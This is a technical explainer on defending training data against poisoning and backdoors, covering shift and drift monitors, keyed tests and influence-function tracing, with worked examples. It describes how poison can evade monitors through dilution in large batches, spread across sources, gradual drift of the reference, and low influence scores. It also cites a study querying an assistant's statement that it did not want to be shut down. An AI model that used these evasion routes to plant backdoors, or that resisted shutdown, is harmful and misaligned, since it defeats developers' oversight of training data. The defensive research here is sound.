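| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The classifier trained to tell the batches apart did badly with little data. It detected 21% of all the shifts with 100 test images and 67% with 10,000, while the best method detected 47% and 79%. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that outlier detection might work better when only 10% of the data is abnormal, which is 100 times the 0.1% poison fraction in the calculations above. They also said they weren't proposing these tests as a defence against worst-case attacks.

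### How poison disappears in an average

To see where the limit comes from, suppose the batch and the reference each contain n = 100,000 examples, and the defender knows the direction in which poison differs from clean data. Clean values have a standard deviation of 1 along that direction, and the poisoned examples lie Δ = 5 standard deviations from the clean average.

If a fraction ε of the batch is poisoned, the batch average moves by εΔ. The difference between two clean batch averages has a standard error of √(1/n + 1/n) = √(2/n). Dividing the movement by the standard error gives the expected test statistic:

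z ≈ εΔ ÷ √(2/n) = εΔ√(n/2).

Here √(n/2) is about 224. An alarm at α = 5% requires z to be above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| What changed in the batch | Movement of the average | z | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 poisoned examples (ε = 0.1%) | 0.005 | 1.1 | No |
| 1,000 poisoned examples (ε = 1%) | 0.05 | 11.2 | Yes |
| Harmless drift in every example | 0.02 | 4.5 | Yes |

The 100 poisoned examples barely change the average, even though each is extremely unusual. A test on individual examples would do much better. If the values follow a bell curve and the poisoned ones are as spread out as the clean ones, flagging everything more than 4 standard deviations above the clean average would catch about 84 of the 100 poisoned examples and about 3 clean ones. Batch tests are more useful when many examples have each shifted slightly.

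The harmless drift raises an alarm because large batches make tiny changes statistically significant. A change of 0.02 standard deviations could come from a new phone camera or a news event. The defender could raise the threshold above 4.5 to ignore the drift, but would then usually miss poison below about 0.4% of the batch.

Larger batches make a fixed number of poisoned examples harder to detect. At the 1.96 threshold, 175 poisoned examples in a batch of 100,000 have about an even chance of being caught. When both batches grow, the number needed for an even chance grows with the square root of the batch size, whereas Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for their backdoor regardless of dataset size. In this example, 250 poisoned documents would probably go undetected once the batches exceeded about 200,000 documents each.

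### Narrowing down a flagged batch

Splitting the data by source can reverse the dilution. Suppose all 100 of the poisoned examples in the worked example came from one website that supplied 1,000 examples. Poison makes up 10% of that website's data and moves its average by 0.5. Compared with the same reference of 100,000, this gives

z ≈ 0.5 ÷ √(1/1,000 + 1/100,000) ≈ 15.7.

The harmless drift of 0.02 now gives a z of only 0.6. Testing 100 such websites would require a Bonferroni threshold of about 3.5, and the poison's z would still be far above it.

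Real sources differ from one another by much more than 0.02 standard deviations, so the same source's earlier data is often a more useful reference. A defender can also split the batch by arrival time to find when the change began and what else changed then. Neither approach helps much against an attacker who spreads poison thinly over many sites and months, for example through public comment sections.

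Comparisons over time also have to allow for regular cycles. Hinder and colleagues showed this while trying to detect a leak from pressure readings in a water network. When they compared consecutive days, the monitor flagged weekends, when people use water differently, but comparing consecutive weeks mainly flagged the leak. For training data, the equivalent would be to compare a weekend's posts with the previous weekend's.

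The classifier trained to tell the batches apart can then rank individual examples. Rabanser and colleagues found that the examples their classifier most confidently assigned to the new batch illustrated the change well. They also searched for examples whose removal would sharply raise the p-value, but the results were unremarkable.

Distribution-shift monitors can also flag plausible-looking suspicious examples in a clean dataset. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had generally treated as a random split. Many of the top-ranked images were sixes, which leaned slightly to the right in the training set but were more open and centred in the test set. A direct comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

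To decide whether a shift was harmful, they used correct labels to measure how often an existing model misclassified the top-ranked examples. The model did well on the MNIST images, so they judged that shift harmless. This check suits a model whose inputs have changed, but it could miss backdoor poison. A model trained on clean data may correctly recognise a dog with a small patch in the corner, although a new model trained on that picture with the label "aeroplane" would learn a dangerous link between the patch and the label. For poisoned data, the defender should also compare the supplied labels with the correct ones, though this doesn't expose clean-label poisoning.

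### Alarms on a continuous stream

Many systems keep updating their models as new data arrives. A stream monitor tracks a number that should stay fairly steady, often the model's error rate on new examples, measured before the model learns from them.

The Page–Hinkley test, for example, keeps a running sum. For each new example, it adds

error − average error so far − tolerance,

where the error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. It raises an alarm when the sum climbs more than a set amount above its lowest point. Suppose a model has long had an error rate of 5%, the tolerance is 1 percentage point, and the alarm level is 50. If the error rate rises to 8%, the sum grows by about 0.02 per example, and the alarm comes after roughly 2,500 examples. If the rate rises only to 5.5%, the sum keeps tending downwards and there is probably no alarm. Wrongly labelled poison at ε =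 0.1% raises the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, and clean-label poison may not raise it at all.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) splits recent data into an older and a newer part and raises an alarm when their averages differ by more than a threshold. It keeps a longer history while the data is stable. EDDM (Early Drift Detection Method) counts the examples between errors, which makes it better at detecting slow changes but worse at detecting sudden ones. Monitors can also compare the features in two windows with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov or MMD test, which does not require labels.

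A single bad reading is weak evidence, so designers often require a change to last before the monitor raises an alarm. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), which concerns models that predict how their surroundings will change, includes a monitor that tracks the variance of the prediction error over windows of 50 steps. It raises an alarm only after the variance exceeds its normal range in five consecutive windows. According to the paper, a rule based on single steps produces many false alarms. Waiting longer reduces false alarms but lets more poisoned data into the training set before anyone responds.

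### When an alarm triggers retraining

Engineers mostly use drift detectors to decide when a model is out of date. After an alarm, the system typically discards the old model and trains a new one on recent data. If the recent data is poisoned, the alarm makes the system learn from it sooner.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tested five standard drift detectors, including EDDM, on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million examples, with 5% to 25% of the labels flipped at random. At 5% and 10%, the classifiers lost accuracy but still performed acceptably. At higher levels, the accuracy of many was close to that of random guessing. With a sixth detector, which Korycki and Krawczyk designed to give corrupted examples less weight, accuracy did not fall sharply even at 25%. All six detectors worked with the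 same type of classifier, so the difference in accuracy probably reflects how well each detector timed the retraining. The experiment did not measure how many poisoned examples the detectors found.

Korycki and Krawczyk also inserted 10 to 100 groups of 250 artificial examples, each forming a consistent pattern. These made up at most 2.5% of any stream, yet all six detectors scored worse on every stream than they had with random label flips. The formula defines the scores as a loss of performance, but the tables present higher values as better, so the scores need some caution. If the tables are right, a small amount of organised poison did more harm than a large amount of random corruption.

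More recent measurements come from malware detection, where software changes constantly and models need frequent updates. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) combined a malware classifier with a drift detector that sent the 500 most unusual files to a human analyst. In one of the two datasets, this was about 8% of a month's files. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled a malicious file as harmless and the drift detector left it out of the 500.

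They used clean-label backdoor poisoning. Against the classifier alone, in the same dataset, adding 100 poisoned files to about 22,000 originals (before the developers' balancing step) gave attack success rates of 87% to 100%. With a drift detector built on an autoencoder, adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files distinct to rebuild them but has limited room near the centre of the harmless class, so it places files with the trigger further out, where they look more unusual.

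In one small autoencoder, the average distance of these files from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. In a larger autoencoder trained on the same data, the distances mostly shrank, so a defender can't assume that more poison will be easier to detect. These detectors also score files individually, so the results don't show how a test on whole batches would have performed.

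### Blind spots and secret tests

Monitors that compare two windows of a stream can miss some changes. Hinder and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data and a sound measure of difference, the missed changes depend only on which windows the monitor compares. It misses a change if the two windows in every pair it compares average out to the same mixture. Switching to another sound measure, such as one with a better kernel, doesn't reveal these changes.

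They confirmed this on artificial streams of 1,000 examples, using MMD with 2,500 permutations. When the change in a stream fell in a monitor's blind spot, that monitor's smallest p-value over the whole stream was typically between 0.2 and 0.7, too high to trigger an alarm. Monitors with other window lengths or reference rules often detected the change in the same stream, with a p-value near zero. Running several monitors with different windows leaves fewer blind spots, because a change goes undetected only if all of them miss it.

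An attacker who knows all the windows and tests may still be able to plan around them. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) proposes keeping part of the test secret. It begins with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one sample tend to be larger than those in another. The test gave a p-value of 0.99 for two obviously different samples of a million values each, because it assumes that a difference would make one sample's values generally larger.

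In the keyed version, the defender draws several random polynomials and keeps them secret. The defender applies each polynomial to every value in both samples, and then runs the ordinary test on the results. If R₁ to R_ℓ are the polynomials, this gives ℓ p-values. Stouffer's method converts each one into a standard normal score z_i and combines them:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_ℓ) ÷ √ℓ.

The defender draws new polynomials for each test and transforms the values with them. The attacker doesn't know which polynomials the defender will use, so it is harder to prepare data that looks normal after the transformation.

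Cheng and colleagues used nine polynomials and samples of 50 values, and ran 1,000 simulations for each of four attacks. The combined p-values stayed near zero for poisoned samples, and clean samples appeared largely unaffected. But each example was a single number, and the suspect samples contained only poisoned values. Secrecy doesn't prevent a small fraction of poison from going undetected in a large batch.

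The choice of polynomials also matters, because some left extreme values at the extremes and the test still missed the difference. In these simulations the coefficients could only be −1, 0 or 1, which allows fewer than 250 polynomials of degree four or less. A real system would need many more to keep an attacker from preparing for all of them. Stouffer's formula also assumes independent tests, but the nine tests use the same data, so the defender should set the threshold using clean samples. Cheng and colleagues add that someone who can alternate between submitting data and querying the updated model may be able to work out which submissions got through.

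### Poison in the reference

A fixed reference goes out of date, so many monitors add newly accepted data to it. This lets an attacker change what counts as normal over time. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a simple case, in which the monitor accepts an example x if it lies within a distance r of the reference average c. After accepting it, the monitor updates the average:

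new c = c + (x − c) ÷ n.

If n stays constant, older data gradually loses its influence, and each accepted example can move the average by up to r/n. An attacker who controls the whole stream therefore needs about Dn examples to move it by D times r. If the monitor keeps all past data in the average, n grows and each new example counts for less, so the attacker needs about n(e^D − 1) examples, where n is the starting size. With n = 1,000 and D = 5, the attacker needs 5,000 examples in the first case and about 147,000 in the second. But keeping all past data also makes the monitor slow to adapt to legitimate changes.

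Kloft and Laskov found that limiting the attacker's share of the data protects the constant-n monitor much better. Suppose a fraction ν of incoming examples are poisoned and the monitor accepts all the clean ones. The poison pulls the average outwards, while the clean examples pull it back more strongly the further it has moved. The two effects balance at a distance of no more than

r × ν ÷ (1 − ν),

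which is only 0.053r when ν is 5%, however long the attack lasts. A limit on false positives helps too, because a reference that has moved a long way starts to reject clean data, and an operator can intervene. The predicted limits closely matched experiments on real web traffic and exploits. They apply to a monitor that measures distance from an average, and a backdoor might need much less movement than an attacker in that setting.

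For batch tests, the defender can keep an old trusted reference alongside the updated one. In the worked example, poison moves the average by 0.005 standard deviations per batch, and comparing each batch with the previous one gives z = 1.1. After 20 such steps, the average has moved by 0.1 standard deviations, and comparing the latest batch with the original reference gives z = 22. Harmless drift that moved the average equally far would give the same result, so someone still has to examine the data before deciding whether to replace the old reference.

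## How influence functions score a training example

Outlier scores and shift monitors measure how unusual data is, not what a model learns from it. Reject on Negative Impact measures the effect on the model, but it requires retraining for every candidate. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing one training example. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small linear models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

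### From an example's weight to a change in loss

Training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. If L(z, θ) is the loss on example z, the average over n training examples is

R(θ) = (1/n) · Σ L(z_i, θ),

and θ̂ is the value of θ that minimises it.

The derivation uses a gradient and a Hessian. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian H is a square table of the second derivatives of R, which describe its curvature. A small move away from θ̂ raises the average loss more in a direction of high curvature than in a direction of low curvature.

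Now suppose one example z gets a small extra weight δ, so that training minimises R(θ) + δL(z, θ) instead. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ) + δ∇L(z, θ) = 0.

If the parameters have moved only a short distance Δθ from θ̂, then ∇R is approximately HΔθ, because ∇R was zero at θ̂ and H gives its rate of change. The gradient of z has also changed a little, but δ multiplies that change, which makes it small enough to ignore. This leaves HΔθ + δ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, or

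Δθ ≈ −δ H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ divides by the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, so the extra weight moves the parameters furthest in the directions where that loss curves least.

A defender usually cares about a query more than about the parameters. A short move Δθ changes the query's loss by ∇L(query)ᵀΔθ, a product that multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. Dividing by δ gives the influence function for the query loss:

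influence = −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting δ to −1/n:

predicted change on removal = (1/n) · ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

If the query pairs a triggered input with the attacker's answer, removing an effective poisoned example should raise the query's loss, so the predicted change in loss for that example is positive.

The derivation assumes a smooth loss, a unique optimum that training has reached, and a small change. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a support vector machine, whose loss isn't smooth because it is two straight lines that meet at a corner. The formula considerably overestimated the effect of removing examples. When they rounded off the corner for the influence calculation, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true changes.

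Neural networks generally violate the assumption of a unique optimum. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, large networks have many optima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The curvature can then be zero or negative in some directions, and the formula no longer holds. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, adding a constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

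### Four numbers and a query

A model with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the training data are 0, 0, 0 and 10, the loss is ½(θ − x)², and the query is 0. This loss is smooth and has one minimum, so the only assumption that might fail is that the change is small.

The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ̂ = 2.5. The gradient for an example x is θ̂ − x, which is 2.5 for each 0 and −7.5 for the 10. The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H⁻¹ is also 1. The query has a gradient of 2.5 and a loss of ½ × 2.5² = 3.125. The formula predicts these changes in the query's loss:

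removing the 10: ¼ × 2.5 × 1 × (−7.5) ≈ −4.69

removing one 0: ¼ × 2.5 × 1 × 2.5 ≈ +1.56.

Here we can find the true changes by retraining. Removing the 10 lowers both the mean and the query's loss to 0, while removing one of the zeros raises the mean to 3.33 and the loss to 5.56.

| Example removed | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 | −4.69 | −3.13 |
| One 0 | +1.56 | +2.43 |

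The signs and the ranking are right, but the first prediction is 50% too large and the second about 36% too small. The first is also impossible, because it would make the query's loss negative. The formula extends the loss in a straight line, but the real loss flattens out as θ approaches 0.

The errors are large because one example is a quarter of the data. With 3,000 zeros and 1,000 tens, the mean is still 2.5, and the prediction for removing a single 10 is within 0.02% of the true change. But if an attacker had added all the tens, the defender would want to know the effect of removing them together. The 1,000 predictions again add up to −4.69, while the true change is −3.13. Accurate scores for single examples therefore don't guarantee an accurate estimate for a group of poisoned ones.

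### Why the curvature matters

The Hessian made no difference in this example, but in a model with many parameters it can change which training examples look helpful. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to separate handwritten 1s from 7s and used an image of a 7 as the query. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared to help and every training 1 appeared to harm, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images have a positive dot product. The full formula correctly identified many of the training 7s as harmful.

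Curvature also matters for rare patterns. Suppose a linear model with a squared loss has a separate yes-or-no feature for a trigger. The curvature along that feature is roughly the share of training examples that contain the trigger. If the share is 0.1%, the inverse Hessian multiplies that part of the gradient by about 1,000, because few other examples constrain that parameter. Damping makes the calculation stable but reduces this effect. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier is only about 90, which can make a rare trigger harder to detect.

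### Affordable approximations for large models

For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided building H at all. They solved for one vector per query,

s = H⁻¹∇L(query),

with methods that repeatedly multiply H by a vector. Each multiplication costs about as much as computing a gradient. After that, scoring an example takes one gradient and one product with s. But Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point out that the solver can need thousands of steps for each query. Before their work, the largest models to which anyone had applied influence functions had 300 million parameters.

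Influence functions have been scaled to models with 52 billion parameters using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces the Hessian H with a much smaller approximation. EK-FAC starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix, a substitute for H that can't have negative curvature under the usual losses, and ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the weight gradient depends on the layer's inputs and the error signal passed back to its outputs. EK-FAC treats these as independent, so it can store one small matrix for each instead of a large one for their combinations. It then corrects the curvature values using measured gradients.

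A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Its full block of the Hessian would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two small matrices used by EK-FAC have 34 million in total. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as the iterative solvers and orders of magnitude faster, although they applied it only to the network's multilayer perceptron layers.

Influence functions still require a gradient for every training example. The query's part of the calculation is the same for all of them, so it needs computing only once. *Usable XAI* (2024) reused it across 100 candidate texts per query. Grosse and colleagues also computed each training gradient once for dozens of queries and used word overlap to select candidates, but they could still search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

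*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 145 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Batching and lower numerical precision made this about 2.5 times faster, and using a 160-million-parameter model as a stand-in reduced it to 7.5 hours. At the original rate, one chip would take more than four years to score the 260 billion tokens in the largest dataset from Souly and colleagues' experiments.

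TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training run. When a model takes a gradient step on example z with learning rate η, its parameters move by −η∇L(z), which lowers the query's loss by about η∇L(query)·∇L(z). TracIn adds up these products at several checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save during training:

TracIn score = Σ_t η_t ∇L(query, θ_t)·∇L(z, θ_t).

A high score means that training on example z helped the model produce the query's output. TracIn needs no solver because it leaves out the curvature term. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *dattri*, a software library and benchmark, that this amounts to assuming the curvature is the same in every direction. TracIn does need saved checkpoints, and it computes one gradient per example at each, so ten checkpoints require ten gradients per example. Grad-Dot, a version that takes less computation, uses only one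 checkpoint.

TRAK shortens the gradients instead. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, divide it into three approximations. TRAK replaces the network with a linear model that matches it near the trained parameters. It then multiplies each gradient, a list of d numbers, by a random matrix to get a list φ of only k numbers, which roughly preserves the products between gradients. Finally, it uses a formula for leaving out one example from a linear model. In its simplified form, the predicted change in the query's output is

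TRAK score = ℓ′(z) · φ(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z),

where Φ contains the shortened gradients of all the training examples and ℓ′(z) is the slope of the loss on z as the model's output changes. The matrix to invert is now k × k. For a million examples and a billion parameters, storing full gradients at four bytes per number would take 4 million gigabytes, but with k = 4,000 it takes 16. TRAK also averages over several trained models to reduce the effect of random variation, which multiplies the cost of both training and scoring.

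Kwon and colleagues designed DataInf for fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. An influence function averages curvature over the examples and then inverts the result, whereas DataInf inverts each example's contribution and then averages. If g_i is the gradient of example i in one layer, DataInf replaces

((1/n) Σ g_i g_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹ with (1/n) Σ (g_i g_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

Each inverse on the right has an exact formula, (1/λ)(I − g_i g_iᵀ / (λ + ‖g_i‖²)), so the calculation uses only gradients and products between them, without a solver or a large matrix.

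The order of averaging and inverting affects the answer, however. The average of 1 and 9 is 5, whose inverse is 0.2, but the average of their inverses is about 0.56. Adding a damping term of 10 to both numbers brings the two results much closer, to 0.067 and 0.072, but also hides most of the difference between the original numbers.

### Self-influence

All these scores need a query, which a defender may not have before the model misbehaves. One alternative is to use each training example as its own query:

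self-influence(z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Self-influence divided by n is the predicted rise in the loss on z if z were left out of training. It is high when the model has to rely on z itself to fit z, because the rest of the data would lead it to a different prediction. In the worked example, the 10 has a self-influence of 7.5² = 56.25 and each 0 has 2.5² = 6.25.

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on 4,147 emails from the Enron spam dataset, after flipping a random 10% of the labels. They simulated a reviewer who checked emails in order of self-influence and corrected any flipped labels. For the same number of emails checked, the reviewer found more flipped labels this way than by starting with the highest training loss or checking in random order.

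Deng and colleagues used the same task to compare methods on larger models. On neural networks, most methods did somewhat better than random guessing, and TRAK did much better. Grad-Cos, which divides the product of two gradients by their lengths, did no better than chance, because any gradient has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself and every example therefore gets the same score.

Flipped labels are relatively easy to detect because they contradict the surrounding data. If the model has learned a poisoned example almost perfectly, the example's gradient is close to zero, so its self-influence tends to be low. Removing one poisoned example can also have little effect when similar ones remain in the training data. The fine-tuned model that Wu and colleagues tested had lower losses on poisoned answers than on clean ones, which suggests that poisoned examples could have low self-influence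 in practice.

### Fragile estimates in deep networks

In an early test, Koh and Liang removed the 500 most influential images one at a time from a set of 55,000 handwritten digits, retraining a simple linear classifier after each removal. The changes in loss closely matched the predictions. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 across the 100 most influential images.

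Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence functions don't always predict the effects of retraining accurately. They began with tiny networks trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, so that they could compute the Hessian exactly. They compared the predicted ranking of training examples with the ranking from retraining, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, but 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it considerably. Because the Hessian was exact, these errors can't come from approximating it poorly. Basu and colleagues attributed them partly to sharper curvature in deeper networks, which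 makes a straight-line estimate less accurate.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) separates the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into five parts. Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while an influence function starts from the trained model. Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to their old values. If the original training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer. These three differences caused most of the disagreement, while the straight-line approximation and solver errors contributed much less.

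They concluded that influence functions give a good answer to a different question, which they called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It asks which parameters minimise

D(θ, θ̂) − L(z, θ)/n + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²,

where D measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved from those of the existing model. In other words, the model should fit z less well while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

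The table shows the rank correlations between influence estimates and three reference values for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

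Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples for each network, so the individual figures are rough. A random example also has a tiny effect, which differences between training runs can easily hide. This probably explains part of the contrast with Koh and Liang's results for the most influential examples. Basu and colleagues had found that even retraining gave noisy results on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset.

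The PBRF is a stable target for testing approximations, but a defender who deletes suspected poison and retrains needs to know what retraining will do. Grosse and colleagues also expect the PBRF to miss large reorganisations inside a network during training. If learning a backdoor involves such a change, even an accurate estimate of the PBRF could understate the poison's effect. Bae and colleagues also found that the straight-line error grew sharply as they removed more examples, as it did in the example of the thousand tens.

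Later work has not removed these doubts. Deng and colleagues found that none of the nine methods in their benchmark did better than chance at predicting how removing a single training example would affect a neural network. TRAK did much better at predicting how models trained on different subsets of the data would behave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

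### Wrong values, useful separation

Tong and colleagues derived how much error each step of TRAK introduces. They compared two extremes: a query identical to a training example, where that example should have a large influence, and a query independent of all the training data.

Replacing the network with a linear model produced errors of the same order of magnitude as the influence itself. The formula for leaving out an example added almost no error. The effect of shortening the gradients depended on how much they were shortened. Going from d numbers to k multiplies the influence of a matching example by about k/d, but that of an unrelated example by about √(k/d). At k/d = 1%, the large scores of matching examples shrink about 100-fold and the small scores of unrelated ones about 10-fold, so the gap between them narrows.

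They checked this on a classifier with 200 parameters. The ratio in the table is the 5th-percentile score for matching examples divided by the 95th-percentile score for unrelated ones. A ratio above 1 means that nearly all the matching examples outscore nearly all the unrelated ones.

| Score | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| After replacing the network with a linear model | 1.49 |
| After the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
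| Gradients shortened to 75% | 1.42 |
| Gradients shortened to 50% | 1.11 |
| Gradients shortened to 25% | 0.89 |
| Gradients shortened to 10% | 0.42 |

The linear model inflated the 5th-percentile score of matching examples from 0.11 to 0.18, but the separation remained. TRAK's exact ranking is therefore unreliable, but TRAK can still produce a shortlist of influential examples if k is large enough. A defender can then retrain without those examples to check whether the behaviour disappears.

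It is harder to tell whether k is large enough for a language model. Shortening a billion-number gradient to 4,000 numbers keeps 0.0004% of its length, a far smaller share than in any row of the table. The necessary k also depends on the size of the true parameters, which nobody knows for a real model, and the main proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples. A poisoned example also usually differs from the query. Tong and colleagues found that influence falls in proportion to the correlation between the example and the query, and separation lasts only while that correlation is strong enough.

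A defender who finds that two methods flag different examples also can't conclude from this alone that one has failed, because the methods may measure different effects. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two such effects on a simple image classifier for which they could compute both accurately. They ranked training examples by the effect of one extra gradient step, as in Grad-Dot, and by the effect of reweighting an example and moving to the new optimum, as in an influence function. The two rankings were almost unrelated.

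### Tests on language models

Influence scores also seem to detect different things in larger models. Grosse and colleagues searched for the pretraining passages that most influenced an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. The top 20 for the 52-billion-parameter model shared few words with the query but had related themes, such as a struggle to survive. Using a small stand-in model might therefore save computing time but miss documents that influence the larger one in a more abstract way.

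Grosse and colleagues found that influence on an ordinary output was usually spread over many training passages rather than concentrated in a handful. Scores also fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the query, even if the passage expressed the same relationship. The researchers inferred how the models generalise from these scores, but didn't confirm the results by retraining the models without the top passages.

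Coalson and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to score each document's influence on a set of toxic outputs, removed the highest-scoring documents, and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced toxicity by 33%, but also raised perplexity by 21% and lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by 13%.

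Many of the highest-scoring documents contained common words and punctuation unrelated to toxicity. Coalson and colleagues got better results after subtracting each document's influence on harmless outputs and scoring individual tokens. They also trained the model to avoid the selected tokens, so the improvement doesn't come from better scores alone. Backdoor poison may be easier to trace than toxic language, because poisoned examples share a trigger while toxic language is scattered through web text.

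## Tracing a bad output back to poisoned examples

Suppose a driver photographs a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it, and an image classifier labels it a speed limit sign. Using the photograph and the wrong label as a query, the defender scores every training example for its influence on that output and checks the highest-scoring examples for a shared feature, such as a sticker. The defender then deletes the suspect examples and retrains the model, or adjusts the existing model's parameters to cancel what it learned from them, which researchers call unlearning. Finally, the defender tests the new model on the same photograph, on other signs with stickers, and on ordinary signs, in case removing the data has made it less accurate.

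The query has to pair the photograph with the label the model gave it. If the defender used the correct label, "stop sign", ordinary pictures of stop signs would probably score highest.

### Why poison can score low

When poisoned examples cause an obvious fault, one would expect them to rank highest for influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, tested this in an unrealistically easy case. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 pictures, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". These networks classified every new zero as an aeroplane, whereas networks trained without the added zeros split new zeros about evenly between the two classes.

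The researchers then used a new zero as the query and tried influence functions, two versions of TracIn, and a method that uses only the network's last layer. None consistently ranked the planted zeros in its top five, and influence functions ranked pictures of frogs highest.

The plain scores failed because the networks had learned the zeros too well. An example's gradient is the product of two slopes:

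∇L(z) = (slope of the loss as the output changes) × (slope of the output as the parameters change).

When the model fits an example almost perfectly, the loss and the first slope are both close to zero, so the example gets a low score regardless of how it affected the model. Because the network learned the same pattern from all the planted zeros, each one had very little loss, often several orders of magnitude less than many clean pictures. TracIn did better than influence functions because it includes checkpoints from before the network had learned the pattern.

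Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy was to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracIn, and leaving out a constant, this gives a score they call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

GAS score = Σ_t η_t × ∇L(query, θ_t)·∇L(z, θ_t) ÷ (‖∇L(query, θ_t)‖ × ‖∇L(z, θ_t)‖).

Suppose that at one checkpoint the query's gradient has length 1. A clean example's gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the query's, while a poisoned example's gradient has length 0.01 and a cosine of 0.9. The dot products are 1 and 0.009, so the clean example ranks far higher. Rescaling the gradients to length 1 changes the scores to 0.1 and 0.9, which puts the poisoned example first. Cosines were useless for self-influence, but they can work here because the query differs from the training examples.

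Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the gain with the AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly equal to the poison fraction for a random one. In the test with the zeros, rescaling raised the AUPRC up to 25-fold. Across four published attacks (backdoors in speech and image classifiers, poisoned text, and clean-label poisoned images), the largest improvement was more than 600-fold. Since the AUPRC can't exceed 1, the plain score in that case must have been below 0.002, so the factor reflects the poor performance of plain influence as much as the benefit of rescaling. GAS ranked the poison almost perfectly for the speech and text attacks, and found most of it for the other two.

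Another version rescales each layer separately. In one image classifier, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the query's gradient. Poison that mainly affected the layers in between could therefore still go unnoticed after ordinary rescaling.

### Changing the query and scoring again

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, left the gradients alone and changed the query. Their defender starts with one affected image and the wrong label the model gave it. They compute every training example's influence on this query, swap the label for a random one, blur, rotate or recolour the image, and compute the scores again. If positive scores mean support for the query's output, then

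change(z) = influence of z on the altered query − influence of z on the original query.

The altered query no longer links the trigger to the attacker's label, so the poisoned examples should lose influence. In the experiments, their influence scores fell consistently, while those of clean examples showed no clear trend. Using only one alteration still gives many false alarms, so the defender repeats the comparison with several alterations and flags an example only if its score drops sharply in nearly all of them.

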